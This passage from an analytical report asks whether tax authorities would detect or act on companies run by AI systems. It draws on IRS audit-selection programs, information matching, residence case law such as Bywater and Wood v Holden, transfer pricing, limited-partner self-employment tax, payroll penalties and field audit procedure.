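| Returns selected for classifiers to review | 150 |
| Returns chosen for audit | 78 |
| Total after adding partnerships involved in related transactions | 82 |

The IRS chose 82 partnerships, about one in 3,450 of the returns that the model analyzed. They had more than $10 billion in assets on average, so this program is irrelevant to most firms, whoever runs them. The IRS ran the model only once, so it never considered another 2,204 partnerships that filed after February 2023.

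Almost all of these audits that have closed so far changed nothing, so the model probably won't reveal AI management as a by-product.

The last row of the table gives more reason to think the authorities would notice. The IRS added four partnerships because they had transactions with partnerships it had already chosen. If one AI system ran a group of companies that traded with each other, an audit of one could lead examiners to the rest, as it could in an ordinary corporate group.

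### The 483 letters

In October 2023, the IRS wrote to 483 large partnerships whose assets at the start of a year did not match those at the end of the year before, and which had not attached a statement explaining the difference. A partnership that ends one year with $50 million in assets, for example, should start the next with $50 million or explain why it didn't. The IRS gave the partnerships 30 days to explain the discrepancy or correct the balance sheet, and they could ask for 15 more.

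The IRS received no reply from 163 of the partnerships. It accepted 138 replies and rejected 182, for reasons such as inadequate documentation. That left 345, or 71%, that had not resolved the discrepancy to the agency's satisfaction. In April 2024, the IRS decided not to audit any of them.

The IRS had run short of staff and time. Two agents were supposed to check each reply simultaneously, but with too few agents, the second check began only after the first was done. The returns were for tax year 2021, and the IRS's usual cut-off for starting an audit is 12 months before the time limit. That cut-off had already passed for returns filed in March 2022 and was about five months away for those filed in September 2022. The IRS also wanted its examiners for other work, including the 82 audits.

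TIGTA considered this unfair to the partnerships that had spent time and money on a reply. It also weakens the claim about AI-run firms, because the IRS had found a specific problem, written to the firms and in many cases received no answer, and still did not audit them. An AI-run firm flagged by a computer might be left alone for the same reasons. It might also never receive this letter, since software can easily check that two balance sheets agree.

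### Matching payments to returns

The IRS matches information returns to tax returns by taxpayer number (IRS, *Publication 1099*, 2026). Matching works less well for companies than for individuals because many payments to companies never appear on an information return.

According to the IRS's *Instructions for Forms 1099-MISC and 1099-NEC*, a business generally doesn't have to report payments to a corporation or to an LLC that has chosen to be taxed as one. Legal fees are an exception. Payments for merchandise, freight and storage generally don't have to be reported whoever receives them, and neither do consumers' personal purchases. For many other payments made in 2026 or later, the reporting threshold has risen to $2,000.

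Card payments fill part of the gap. The company that settles them reports the total to the IRS on a separate form, 1099-K.

Suppose half of Company B's $2.4 million comes from card payments and half from business customers who pay by bank transfer. The card processor would report $1.2 million to the IRS, but the business customers would generally report nothing because B is a corporation. If B's return showed only $900,000 of receipts, it would conflict with the processor's report, and the IRS could ask why. If B were a partnership selling services, its business customers would generally have to report their payments too.

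Matching would reveal even less about how B is managed. B would have to report what it paid many of its unincorporated contractors, but not the $900,000 it spent on cloud and AI services if, as is likely, it bought them from corporations.

### Fraud filters and tips

The IRS's closest thing to a test of whether a business is real is a set of fraud filters. The IRS's *Return Integrity and Verification Operation Business Master File Procedures* (2025), part of its staff manual, explains that two computer systems score business returns for signs of identity theft and "entity fabrication". The signs include an employer identification number that doesn't exist or that belongs to another, legitimate business. Staff then research the suspicious cases and can write to the business or lock its account.

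These filters are meant to stop improper refunds. A fraudster might invent a business, claim that it had overpaid its tax and ask for the money back. An AI-run firm would normally have its own valid number. If it also paid its tax and claimed no refund, the filters would be unlikely to flag it.

An AI-run firm that used an invented person or a stolen identity would be more likely to be flagged. But a filter that caught the false identity would show only that somebody had lied, and a human fraudster would be the more familiar explanation.

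The manual also covers referrals and leads from banks. Members of the public can report suspected tax fraud too, and the IRS pays some whistleblowers a reward. Tips differ from every other method because the sender can describe something that isn't on a return. A contractor could write that nobody at Company B ever seems to make a decision and that all the instructions come from software.

That would be direct evidence of AI control, but a tip is most useful to the IRS if it also suggests unpaid tax. A firm with few human staff has fewer insiders who could send one.

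### The newer AI tools

The IRS had 126 active AI projects in June 2025, up from 10 in its first list in August 2022, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of the 126, 43 were for tax compliance and fraud detection, and 18 of those were in operation. In most cases, the software produces a risk score or a recommendation, and an official decides whether to open an audit or investigation.

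The number of AI uses at the IRS has kept growing. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reported in late September that the agency had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them. Days later, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reported that the IRS had made more than 4,000 hires during the year. Its headcount was still mostly unchanged from its level after the 2025 cuts, which removed more than a quarter of its workforce.

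More software doesn't necessarily lead to more audits. One official told GAO that the IRS might not deploy a model for prioritizing returns because it might no longer have the staff to audit them. Officials also warned that fewer audits would mean fewer results for training future models.

None of the uses GAO describes involves looking for AI-run firms. Such a project could still exist, because 65 of the 126 uses were too sensitive for public reporting or were exempt research, and GAO found that the list omitted some tools for building criminal cases. But a model that learns from examples would need a set of firms the IRS already knew were AI-run, and it is hard to see where the agency would have got one.

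### Possible warning signs

The best argument that an AI-run firm would stand out is that it could combine several unusual traits, such as large receipts, no staff, rapid growth and an owner in another country. Byrnes writes that tax authorities' software can detect some of these, including a payroll too small for the size of the business and revenue that grows without a matching change in labor.

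| Sign | How the IRS could notice | Who else shows it |
|---|---|---|
| No return | Its records list the returns it expects from a business; information returns may show income | Dormant companies, disorganized owners, tax evaders |
| Income lower than others reported | Matching | Firms with bookkeeping errors, tax evaders |
| False identity | Fraud filters | Refund fraudsters |
| High receipts and no wages | Comparing lines on the return | Holding companies, funds, one-person businesses |
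| Fast growth | Comparing several years' returns | Successful start-ups, firms that buy a competitor |
| Foreign owner | Schedule G and Form 5472 | Subsidiaries of foreign companies |
| Large cloud and AI bill | Comparing lines on the return | Software companies |

The first three signs suggest that a firm has broken the rules, which gives the IRS good reason to contact it. They aren't evidence of AI control, because a firm can file on time or fail to file whether a human or an AI system runs it.

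AI-run firms would commonly report high receipts and no wages, but this is also normal for a holding company, which exists to own shares in other companies. A fund typically pays an outside manager instead of employing anyone, and a one-person business may rely on contractors. If a firm pays no wages but pays contractors a lot, an examiner might suspect that some of them are really employees, which is an ordinary employment tax question.

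Fast growth would make an AI-run firm stand out more. Most businesses have to hire people to grow, while an AI-run firm could rent more computing power instead. TIGTA's 2025 report suggested that the IRS add an algorithm to look for unusual trends over several years. (The IRS replied that it already combined different methods where appropriate.) But Company A, where a human makes the decisions and buys the same AI services as B, could grow just as fast with just as few employees.

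Foreign ownership is the weakest of the seven. It may lead the IRS to check payments between the company and its owner, but it gives almost no indication of whether the managers are human.

In countries that rely on invoice data, an AI-run firm might look like a shell company. According to Byrnes, officials who suspect a chain of false invoices ask, among other things, whether the supplier has employees, premises or purchases of its own. An AI-run firm could lack employees and premises, but it would still have real customers and purchases such as computing, so a closer look should distinguish it from a company that exists only to issue invoices. Byrnes also warns that an inconsistency in the data may have a lawful explanation.

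Combining the signs makes a big difference, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 1,000 of the 1,557,525 corporations that filed for tax year 2021 were AI-run. Suppose also that all 1,000 had high receipts and no wages, and that 10% of the other corporations did too. (These percentages are invented.)

share of flagged firms that are AI-run = 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 155,652) = 0.6%

Now add a second test, that receipts doubled in a year. If half of the AI-run firms passed it, but only 2% of the ordinary firms without wages did, the list would shrink to 500 AI-run firms and 3,113 others:

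share of flagged firms that are AI-run = 500 ÷ (500 + 3,113) = 14%

If the real percentages were anything like these, a tax authority could probably use two simple tests to make a useful list of possible AI-run firms from returns it already holds. About one firm in seven on the list would be AI-run. The authority would have to investigate 3,613 companies to find 500 AI-run firms, and it would miss the other 500. Those 3,613 investigations would equal more than half the corporate audits that the IRS opened for tax year 2021. Most of the companies on the list might owe nothing extra, so an agency that judges its audits partly by how many end with no change would have little reason to try.

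Whether a firm reports its tax honestly would probably affect its chance of being flagged more than whether an AI runs it. If Company B files on time, reports all of its receipts and pays what it owes, matching will find no shortfall and the fraud filters will find a valid number. B could still get a high score for its unusual costs or be selected for a research sample. If B leaves out income that a card processor has reported, claims a false refund or stops filing, the IRS will have a reason to contact it that has nothing to do with AI.

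## When does the tax owed depend on who makes the decisions?

Company B, the hypothetical AI-run firm, owes $210,000 on its $1 million of taxable income, and it would owe the same if its officer made every decision. That is why an examiner can usually ignore the question of who runs a company. But a tax authority can't settle the following four questions without looking into who decides:

| Tax question | What the authority has to find out | What usually starts the inquiry | Would a domestic AI-run firm that pays its taxes face it? |
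|---|---|---|---|
| Where is a company resident? | Where somebody makes its top decisions | Untaxed profits of a company formed abroad | No, unless another country claims it |
| How should related companies divide their profits? | Whose people control the risks | Dealings with an affiliate, usually a foreign one | Only if it has such an affiliate |
| Does a limited partner owe self-employment tax? | Whether the partner manages the business | A working partner who leaves profits out of the tax | Possibly, if it is a limited partnership |
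| Who is personally liable for unpaid payroll tax? | Who chose which bills to pay | Tax that the company withheld and did not hand over | No |

### Company residence

Australia taxes a resident company on its worldwide income, but a non-resident company only on income from Australian sources. A company formed in Australia is always resident. A company formed elsewhere is resident if it carries on business in Australia and either Australian residents control its voting power or it has its "central management and control" there.

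Central management and control means the high-level decisions about a company's policy and direction, not the daily running of a mine or a shop. De Beers had its head office and diamond mines in South Africa, but in the leading case, decided in 1906, Britain's House of Lords held that the company was resident in England because directors meeting in London controlled the diamond contracts, the development of the mines and the use of the profits.

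The board normally makes such decisions, so a company normally resides where its board meets. Residence is harder to determine when the board is nominal and only carries out somebody else's decisions. The fullest treatment of that problem is the High Court of Australia's decision in *Bywater Investments Limited v Commissioner of Taxation* (2016).

### The Bywater case

Four companies had made profits by trading shares on the Australian Stock Exchange. On paper, almost nobody connected with them was Australian:

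| Company | Formed in | Named directors |
|---|---|---|
| Bywater Investments | Bahamas | Peter Borgas, his wife and a Bahamian company |
| Chemical Trustee | United Kingdom | Borgas, his wife and their son |
| Derrin Brothers Properties | United Kingdom | Borgas and his wife |
| Hua Wang Bank | Samoa | Mostly employees of a Samoan trust company |

Borgas lived in Neuchâtel, Switzerland, where his business supplied directors to other people's companies. A company owned by London accountants held Chemical Trustee's shares on behalf of a Cayman Islands company, whose only recorded shareholder and director was Borgas.

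Chemical Trustee filed no Australian tax returns, on the grounds that Borgas ran it from Switzerland. In August 2010, the Commissioner of Taxation assessed it for A$1.86 million of tax on A$6.2 million of income, plus a 75% penalty for not filing, according to the Federal Court of Australia's trial judgment, *Hua Wang Bank Berhad v Commissioner of Taxation* (2014). The Commissioner also issued assessments to the other companies that day.

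Borgas testified that he owned the Cayman company and made all of Chemical Trustee's commercial decisions. The trial judge, Justice Perram, found this untrue and found that some of the supporting documents were contrived. The Controller was Vanda Gould, an accountant in Sydney.

The Commissioner put forward 18 strands of evidence about Chemical Trustee alone. They included Gould's explicit instructions about investments, his close supervision of its banking and accounts, and loans to businesses associated with him. A deed recorded that the shares in the Cayman company were really Gould's. The Cayman company's articles also gave him the power to appoint members, who could replace the directors.

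The minutes supported the same conclusion because they recorded no discussion of real business by either board. Apart from annual general meetings, the boards of Chemical Trustee and Derrin seldom met more than once a year, and they dealt with formalities such as adopting the accounts. Gould also handled Borgas's travel arrangements for the court case, from which the judge inferred that Gould was running the lawsuit too. The judge concluded that "nothing happened in Neuchâtel but the generation of pieces of paper".

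Former directors of Hua Wang Bank openly said they had always acted on Gould's directions. Three of them added that they would have refused an unlawful transaction. The judge gave this assurance little weight because they knew too little about the business to recognize an unlawful transaction.

In the High Court, the companies argued that these facts were irrelevant because a board has the legal power to run a company, so control lies with the board unless an outsider has a legal right to command it or bypasses it altogether. All five judges rejected the argument. If directors merely carry out an outsider's decisions, the company's central management and control is where the outsider makes those decisions, even if the directors keep careful minutes.

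The judges distinguished an earlier case, *Esquire Nominees*, in which directors on Norfolk Island had followed a tax scheme that Australian accountants had designed in every detail. The directors had considered the scheme, accepted that it was in the beneficiaries' interest, and would have refused to do something they thought improper, so they were still in control. They differed from Borgas because they used their own judgment, regardless of how often they said yes.

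The earliest disputed profits dated from 2001. The trial took 23 days in 2013, and the High Court gave its judgment in November 2016, more than six years after the assessments.

Bywater is the best evidence that a tax authority can find a Controller behind nominal officers. The Commissioner succeeded despite nominee shareholders, offshore companies and false testimony, partly because the companies had to prove that they were not resident. But the authority also had millions of dollars of untaxed profit to pursue and came to court with a particular man in mind. Without Gould's instructions and the deed, it would have had to rely on sparse minutes, which many honest small companies also have.

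### Wood v Holden

A British case with a similar structure came out the other way. Ron and Gail Wood wanted to sell their Birthdays chain of card shops, and Price Waterhouse designed a plan to reduce the capital gains tax. The facts appear in the Court of Appeal's *Wood & Anor v Inspector of Taxes* (2006), which lawyers call *Wood v Holden*:

1. The Woods gave nearly half of the shares in their holding company to a British Virgin Islands company that belonged to family trusts.
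2. On July 18, 1996, the Virgin Islands company bought a dormant Dutch company, Eulalia, whose sole managing director became a trust company of the bank ABN AMRO.
3. Five days later, it agreed to sell the shares to Eulalia for £23.7 million, using an agreement that Price Waterhouse had drafted.
4. In October, Eulalia sold them to the real buyer for £30.8 million.

If Eulalia was resident in the United Kingdom, the Woods owed about £12.3 million. The tribunal that first heard the case decided that Eulalia was resident there, but a High Court judge reversed the decision in 2005 and the Court of Appeal agreed with him. According to TaxationWeb's *Company residence central management and control*, the reason was that Eulalia's director had not left the decisions to others, since the director's representatives had signed the documents and accepted the agreement.

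In both cases the directors accepted a plan somebody else had written, but the courts found that Eulalia's board had control in *Wood v Holden* and that the boards of Gould's companies did not. The Australian judges pointed out that Eulalia had existed for a single transaction, while Gould's companies had traded for years. They added that if *Wood v Holden* allowed a board to carry out instructions without considering them, Australian courts should not follow it.

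British judges have also disagreed with one another. In *Development Securities v HMRC* (2020), a tribunal decided that several Jersey companies were resident in the United Kingdom, a higher tribunal reversed that decision, and the Court of Appeal restored it. The residence test is workable for a man like Gould, but its result is unpredictable when directors give the decisions a little thought.

### Treaties and American companies

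When two countries both treat a company as resident, many tax treaties assign it to the country where it has its "place of effective management". In her separate judgment in Bywater, Justice Gordon quoted the OECD's explanation that this is where people in substance make the key management and commercial decisions. She warned that this concept differs from central management and control, although both were in Sydney in that case. The OECD's newer model treaty leaves cases of dual residence to the two tax authorities, who consider effective management along with the place of incorporation and other facts.

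The United States uses a much simpler rule for its own tax. Under section 7701 of the Internal Revenue Code, a corporation is domestic if it was formed under federal law or the law of a state. The IRS can therefore establish Company B's residence from its certificate of incorporation. That residence would not change if B's officer moved to Portugal or its AI system ran on servers in Iceland. A company formed in the Bahamas but run from Chicago is a foreign corporation, although it owes US tax on its Chicago business.

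American courts sometimes look for a company's "nerve center", the place where its officers direct it, but they do this to decide which courts can hear a lawsuit. The Australian judges noted this when they cited the US Supreme Court's *Hertz Corp v Friend* (2010).

The United Kingdom also treats companies formed there as resident, except some that a treaty assigns to another country. Tax authorities in the three countries would therefore not normally question the residence of a domestic AI-run firm, but a foreign authority could. For example, if a person in Sydney made Company B's main decisions and B did business in Australia, the Australian authority could claim B as a resident.

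### Residence when software decides

Lawyers have begun to ask what would happen if AI, rather than people, made a company's decisions. In *AI and tax*, an article from the Australian law firm MinterEllison, Geale and Varrasso (2026) expect some strategic decisions to move from boards to AI systems. They think a foreign company could then arguably have its central management and control in Australia. In *Tax due diligence in the age of AI* (2026), they advise anyone buying a company to check whether AI on servers in another country is exercising control. They don't say how a court would decide.

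The location of the servers seems a poor answer, because a cloud provider can move an AI system to another country without changing how the system manages the company. It also fits badly with the older cases. Justice Gordon quoted a ruling that what counts is "the place of the personal control over" a business rather than where it physically operates. A court that gave weight to the word "personal" would probably look for a human who set the AI system's goals or could overrule it.

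The nominal officer would be another candidate. An officer who read the AI system's proposals, understood them and would refuse a bad one would resemble the Norfolk Island directors, and the company would reside with that officer. But that officer would be making the decisions, so the firm would hardly be AI-run. An officer who signed whatever the system produced would resemble Borgas, except that a court would find no person like Gould making the decisions. If the company had to prove where it was controlled, as in Bywater, it might lose simply because it had no good answer.

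### Pricing between related companies

Companies with the same owner can choose the prices they charge each other, so they can shift profit to the one with the lower tax rate. Most countries require them to use an "arm's length" price, the price unrelated companies would have agreed on. An unrelated company would expect a large reward for taking on a large risk or developing a valuable invention, so the arm's length price depends partly on which company does these things.

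The OECD's transfer pricing guidelines, which many countries follow, don't accept the contract as the final word on this. In simplified form, an authority proceeds like this:

1. It identifies the important risks, such as the risk that a new product fails, and the company that bears each one under the contracts.
2. It finds out whose people decide whether to take the risk and how to respond to it.
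3. It checks which company could afford the loss.
4. If the company that bears the risk on paper doesn't control it or couldn't afford it, the authority assigns the risk, and the profit or loss that goes with it, to one that does both.

For inventions, brands and software, the tax authority also looks at who developed, enhanced, maintained, protected and exploited them. Owning the rights doesn't by itself entitle a company to all of the profit. American regulations also count managerial control as a factor in deciding who bears a risk.

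Suppose Company B's owner also owns an Irish company with no staff, which holds the rights to B's AI system and charges B $900,000 a year to use it. Engineers at a third company, in California, make all the improvements to the system, and the Irish company pays nothing for their work. If that work is worth $400,000, the IRS could add that amount to the Californian company's income and charge another $84,000 in tax.

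Courts sometimes give decision-making less weight than tax authorities would like. Cameco, a Canadian uranium producer, had a Swiss subsidiary hold contracts to buy uranium, and the price then rose sharply. Canada's tax authority argued that the parent had performed the important functions and should pay tax on the profits. The Tax Court of Canada ruled for Cameco in 2018, and an appeal court upheld the decision in 2020.

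AI complicates the second step of the procedure. Geale and Varrasso point out that the Australian tax office's guidance on moving intellectual property between countries calls for evidence that assumes people make the decisions. They give the example of an AI system on an American server that sets prices and manages customers for an Australian firm, and say it is hard to determine under current rules where the resulting profit belongs.

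Under the OECD's guidelines, a company can hire somebody else to handle a risk from day to day and still control it if the company's own people set the objectives, judge the results and can end the arrangement. A firm might treat its AI system as this kind of contractor if it had one competent person to supervise it. A nominal officer would not be enough, because under the guidelines signing documents and minuting decisions made elsewhere does not normally count as controlling a risk.

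A domestic AI-run firm with no affiliates would never face this inquiry, but one that bought its AI management from a foreign affiliate could, even if it had paid all the tax it thought it owed. The IRS would then ask what the $900,000 was for, and an accurate answer would be that the affiliate's software runs the company. Of the four questions, this one is probably the most likely to reveal AI management at a large multinational, because such groups already have to document who does what.

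### Limited partners

Self-employed Americans pay for Social Security and Medicare through self-employment tax. The rate is 15.3% on most of their earnings up to an annual limit, and lower above it. A partner generally owes this tax on their share of the partnership's business profit. The law exempts the share of "a limited partner, as such", a term Congress did not define, but still taxes guaranteed payments for services.

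Managers of hedge funds and other investment firms became limited partners in the management company, worked there full time and left their share of its profit out of the self-employment tax. Soroban Capital Partners, a New York hedge fund manager, had three such principals. Current Federal Tax Developments' *The Soroban Capital Partners SECA Tax Controversy* puts the disputed profit shares at over $140 million. Incomes of that size are mostly subject only to the Medicare part of the tax, at 3.8%, so the tax would be very roughly $5 million.

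The Tax Court ruled in 2023 that a partner's legal title doesn't by itself determine the tax owed. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the court required a "functional analysis" of what the partner does in the partnership. In 2025, the court applied that analysis to Soroban's principals and ruled against them.

In January 2026, the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected the functional analysis by two votes to one in a case about the consulting firm Sirius Solutions. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, the court held that a limited partner is simply a partner in a limited partnership who has limited liability. On that view, a limited partner could manage the whole business and still be exempt.

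Madeley's *Whiplash* (2026) reports that the court had rewritten its test by August. The court withdrew the January opinion and issued a new one under the name *K Alain*, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *Payroll Taxes Part IV* (2026).

On September 17, the Second Circuit, which covers New York, decided the Soroban appeal. The Real Estate Roundtable's *Tax Policy Roundup* reports that the three principals lost because they exercised managerial control. Law360's *2nd Circ. Forges Own Path In Limited Partner Tax Ruling* describes the result as similar to the Fifth Circuit's new result, but says practitioners see differences in the reasoning that the IRS, Congress or the Supreme Court will have to resolve. As of late October, the First Circuit had not decided a third appeal, about Denham Capital.

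For now, a limited partner with a large managerial role is likely to lose the exemption in both circuits that have ruled. None of these cases involved an AI system, but the rulings imply that human limited partners who do nothing while an AI system runs the partnership have a better claim to the exemption than Soroban's principals did.

Take a limited partner whose share of the profit is $100,000. The tax applies to 92.35% of earnings, so a partner who managed the business would owe:

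self-employment tax = $100,000 × 0.9235 × 0.153 = about $14,130

A partner who did nothing would owe none of this tax. If an examiner doubted this and asked who ran the business, the partner could save $14,130 by truthfully saying that software did. This is a rare case in which a taxpayer has a financial reason to tell the IRS that an AI system is in charge.

The effect is limited, though. Passive partners with high incomes generally owe a 3.8% tax on investment income instead, which cancels much of the saving. A general partner owes self-employment tax even without doing any work, and it remains unclear how the tax applies to LLC members. A limited partnership must have a general partner, so a limited partner could say that the general partner runs the business, and an examiner might accept that without inquiring further. It is also unclear whether someone who set up the AI system and could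 overrule it would count as a manager.

The question normally comes up only if the IRS audits the partnership, and it audits about one partnership return in 1,000. The IRS can't settle the question from the general or limited partner box on Schedule K-1, because that box records a partner's liability for the partnership's debts rather than the work the partner does.

### Unpaid payroll taxes

When a company pays its staff, it must withhold their income tax and their half of Social Security and Medicare tax, and pass the money on to the government. The people running a struggling company may be tempted to spend it on rent or suppliers instead. Section 6672 of the Internal Revenue Code therefore makes individuals liable for it, through what the IRS calls the trust fund recovery penalty.

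Suppose a company owes its staff $100,000 in wages for a quarter. It withholds $12,000 for income tax and $7,650 for Social Security and Medicare, then uses the $19,650 to pay its cloud provider. The IRS can demand the full $19,650 as a penalty from anyone who was responsible for paying the tax and willfully failed to do so. More than one person can be liable, but the IRS collects the amount only once. The penalty does not include the company's own matching contribution of $7,650.

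A responsible person is someone with the duty and the power to see that the company pays the tax. To identify one, the IRS looks at who could sign checks, who hired and fired staff and, above all, who decided which bills to pay. A job title alone is not enough. A responsible person acts willfully if they pay other creditors first while knowing that the tax is due or recklessly ignoring the risk, even if they don't wish to cheat the government.

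A boss's orders do not excuse a company officer from personal liability for unpaid payroll taxes. In *Howard v. United States* (1983), an officer's boss had told him not to pay the company's payroll taxes. The officer had the authority to sign checks and used it to pay other creditors. The Fifth Circuit held him personally liable, although he might have lost his job if he had paid the tax.

This comes closer than anything else in American tax practice to asking who a company's Controller is. If Company B failed to pass on its payroll taxes, the IRS would ask who had chosen to pay the cloud bill instead, and the accurate answer would be the AI system. The system could not owe the penalty, because the law imposes it on persons. The IRS would therefore look for a human who could have overruled the system, most obviously an officer with access to the bank account. After *Howard*, that officer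 would gain little by saying that the instructions came from software. An officer who never knew about the unpaid tax would have a better argument, unless the ignorance was reckless.

But an AI-run firm that pays its taxes would never be asked that question, and a firm without employees has no payroll taxes to miss. Company B's only wages are the $60,000 it pays its officer, from which it would withhold $4,590 a year in Social Security and Medicare tax, plus income tax. Software can also pay a regular bill on time more reliably than most people, so missed payroll taxes might be rarer in AI-run firms, at least while they had money.

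### Taxing the AI system itself

*Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues, 2025) proposes making an autonomous AI system a legal person and a taxpayer, separate from the company that owns it. Tax authorities would then tax the AI system instead of looking for a human decision-maker.

One proposal is that the countries where an AI system's users are should tax its profits, because the usual tests for where to tax profits fail. The system's programmers may live in one country, its owner may be a company in a second, and its servers may be in a third. The system is not located anywhere in the sense that tax treaties require, and staff and premises contribute little to its profits.

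Avi-Yonah and colleagues define "autonomous" broadly, to cover any AI system whose behavior neither its programmers nor its owner can dictate, replicate or predict. They count ChatGPT as an example. The tax scholar Lucas de Lima Carvalho had reserved the word for AI that manages its own resources and that no human controls directly or indirectly. Carvalho considers a person to be in control of an AI system if they own it, profit from it and can switch it off. Avi-Yonah and colleagues drop the condition that no human be in control because it would exclude every current system.

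The proposal would work in roughly this way:

1. An owner would be strictly liable for everything its AI system did unless it put the system in a separate company with no other assets. The law could also simply require this.
2. The owner would measure the harm the system caused, such as the share of its answers that were false, and the IRS would audit the measurement.
3. The tax rate on the system's income would rise with the harm.

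The tax is meant to make owners remove the harm, so ideally it would raise no revenue. Other scholars who have considered AI as a taxpayer are more cautious. As Avi-Yonah and colleagues report, Christina Dimitropoulou argues that giving AI legal personality only for tax purposes would cost more to administer than it was worth. Xavier Oberson would make an AI system a taxpayer only once it had an "electronic ability to pay".

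The separate companies would give the tax authority a list of AI products, but not of the firms those products run. If Company B rented its AI manager from a large provider, the provider's system would be the new taxpayer and B would be one of its users. The authority would need to know which country B was in, but not whether B used the system to write advertisements or to make all its decisions.

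The proposal might even reduce the chance of discovering that an AI runs a firm. Justice Perram worked out who ran Chemical Trustee because the tax depended on it. If the tax depended instead on where an AI system's users were, a court would not have that reason to ask who made a company's decisions.

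## What would an auditor learn about who decides, and what could follow?

In the Bywater case, the tax depended on who ran the companies, and the trial took 23 days. When the IRS audits a small domestic corporation, the tax seldom depends on who runs it, but the examiner still has to understand the business well enough to decide whether to trust its books. To do that, the examiner asks about people, and some of those questions would be awkward for an AI-run firm.

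### A field audit, step by step

The Internal Revenue Manual, the IRS's instructions to its staff, covers the whole audit process. Before contacting the company, the examiner reads the return, compares it with earlier years and looks for public information about the business.

Some AI-run firms would be obvious at this point. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. An AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices, hires employees and posts monthly updates on the shop's blog. An examiner who read the blog would know about Luna before writing the first letter.

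Suppose Company B, the hypothetical AI-run firm, has no such blog. The examiner would have several later chances to ask who makes its decisions:

| Stage | What the examiner does | Possible question | Why the examiner would ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | Writes to the company and arranges a meeting | Who knows the business best? | To interview the right person |
| Interview | Asks about the company's history, operations and accounts | Who runs it day to day, and who handles the money? | To judge whether all the income reached the books |
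| Visit | Looks at the premises, staff and equipment | Who works here, and what do they do? | To check that the business matches the return |
| Internal controls | Follows sales and payments through the accounts | Who approves a payment, and who checks it? | To decide how far to trust the books |
| Minutes and contracts | Reads the board's decisions | Who approved this loan or bonus? | To find dealings with owners that affect the tax |
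| Document requests | Asks in writing for invoices and other proof | What was this expense for? | To test the deduction |
| Closing | Explains any changes and asks the company to agree | Who can sign for the company? | To make the agreement binding |

The interview is probably the auditor's best chance to learn who decides. Under the manual, the examiner should talk to whoever knows most about the company's finances and history. At Company A that is the officer. Nobody fits the description at Company B, where the officer spends 2% of a working year on the company and the investor takes no part. B's officer might have to look up the answer to every question about customers or suppliers. An examiner could find that odd, although plenty of small business owners also refer questions about money to their bookkeeper.

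The review of internal controls bears more directly on who decides. An examiner worries when one person both makes payments and records them, because nobody else would catch a mistake or a theft. At B, the AI system does both. If the examiner asked who approves a payment of $10,000, the accurate answer would be "the software". But ordinary companies automate payments too, so the examiner might just write "automated" in the file and test some extra transactions against the bank statements.

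A visit would add little. B, like many online businesses, might have no premises beyond the officer's desk, and its minutes could be complete without showing where the proposals came from.

An audit by mail, which is rare for corporations, offers few of these chances. If the IRS questioned B's $900,000 of cloud and AI services, invoices and proof of payment would normally be enough.

### The officer's pay and the contractors

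Two routine questions could make B's management matter to its tax bill, even though it has no foreign affiliates and pays its payroll taxes.

An auditor could ask what each officer does for $60,000. A company can deduct pay only if the amount is reasonable and the person actually provided the services. A's officer works full time and earns $30 an hour, assuming a 2,000-hour year. B's officer works 40 hours a year and earns $1,500 an hour. If the IRS decided that only $6,000 was reasonable, B would lose $54,000 of its deduction and owe another $11,340 in tax.

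B could reply that it is paying someone to accept the legal responsibilities of an officer, which may be worth more than the hours suggest. The IRS challenges pay mostly when the recipient owns part of the company, since excessive pay can then be a disguised dividend. B's officer owns no stock, so a challenge is unlikely. But an examiner could easily ask about the officer's duties, especially after seeing the 2% on Form 1125-E.

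The examiner might also ask who tells B's contractors what to do. Examiners routinely check whether a company has filed the right employment tax returns, and B pays contractors $150,000. A worker is generally an employee if the business has the right to control how the work is done as well as the result. If B's AI system sent the contractors detailed instructions all day, that would support treating them as employees, because the instructions would still be B's.

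Under section 3509 of the Internal Revenue Code, a company that misclassified its workers generally owes 10.68% of their pay (up to the Social Security limit) if it filed the right information returns and did not intentionally disregard the rules. For B that would be $16,020. An examiner pursuing this point would have good reason to record that software gave the orders.

### Who has to answer the questions

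The examiner may never meet the officer, because section 7521 lets a lawyer, certified public accountant or other qualified representative with a written power of attorney attend an interview in the company's place. The IRS can ask the officer to come too, but cannot require it without a summons. An officer with authority to bind the company must sign the power of attorney. The representative must be human, so an AI system could not take the role.

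A representative can often explain the accounts better than the officer could, but may not know who chose a supplier. The representative could ask the company, and at B the answer might come from the AI system. Representatives are not allowed to knowingly give the IRS false information. If a representative causes unreasonable delay, the examiner can get a supervisor's permission to contact the company directly.

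Under section 7602, the IRS can summon an officer or employee to testify under oath and bring records. In *United States v. Powell* (1964), the Supreme Court set four conditions:

1. The IRS has a legitimate purpose.
2. The information may be relevant to that purpose.
3. The IRS does not already have it.
4. The IRS has followed the required steps.

Checking a deduction for the officer's pay would be a legitimate purpose for a summons, but curiosity about AI would not. If the officer ignored the summons, the IRS would have to ask a federal court to enforce it.

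The IRS cannot summon an AI system, which is not a person, but it can summon the system's records. B would have to produce its own logs, because a corporation has no Fifth Amendment right to withhold its papers. The officer could still refuse to give answers that might be incriminating. The IRS could also summon account records from the AI provider, but B would normally get notice and could ask a court to block the summons. Section 7612 limits summonses for the source code of accounting and tax software, but it is unclear whether that would protect a general-purpose AI system that also kept a company's books.

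If an examiner asked who chose the cloud provider, a truthful officer of B would have to name the AI system. If asked about payments, the officer would have to admit to not reviewing them. These admissions would come only in reply to specific questions. If the examiner asked just for the name of B's president, the officer could answer accurately without mentioning the AI.

An audit can do what LoPucki hoped a disclosure law would do. A nominal officer can sign a tax return truthfully but would have to lie to an auditor to claim the AI system's decisions as their own. Under section 1001 of the federal criminal code, knowingly making a material false statement to a federal official is a crime even if the speaker is not under oath, with a maximum sentence of five years in most cases. An officer who had no part in any tax fraud would be taking a large risk by lying to hide something that is probably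 legal.

### What an examiner could do with the discovery

Suppose the officer tells the examiner everything. The tax code does not make it an offence for a company to let software make its decisions, and doing so does not change its income or deductions, apart from the special cases already described. If B's figures are right, the examiner should close the audit with no change.

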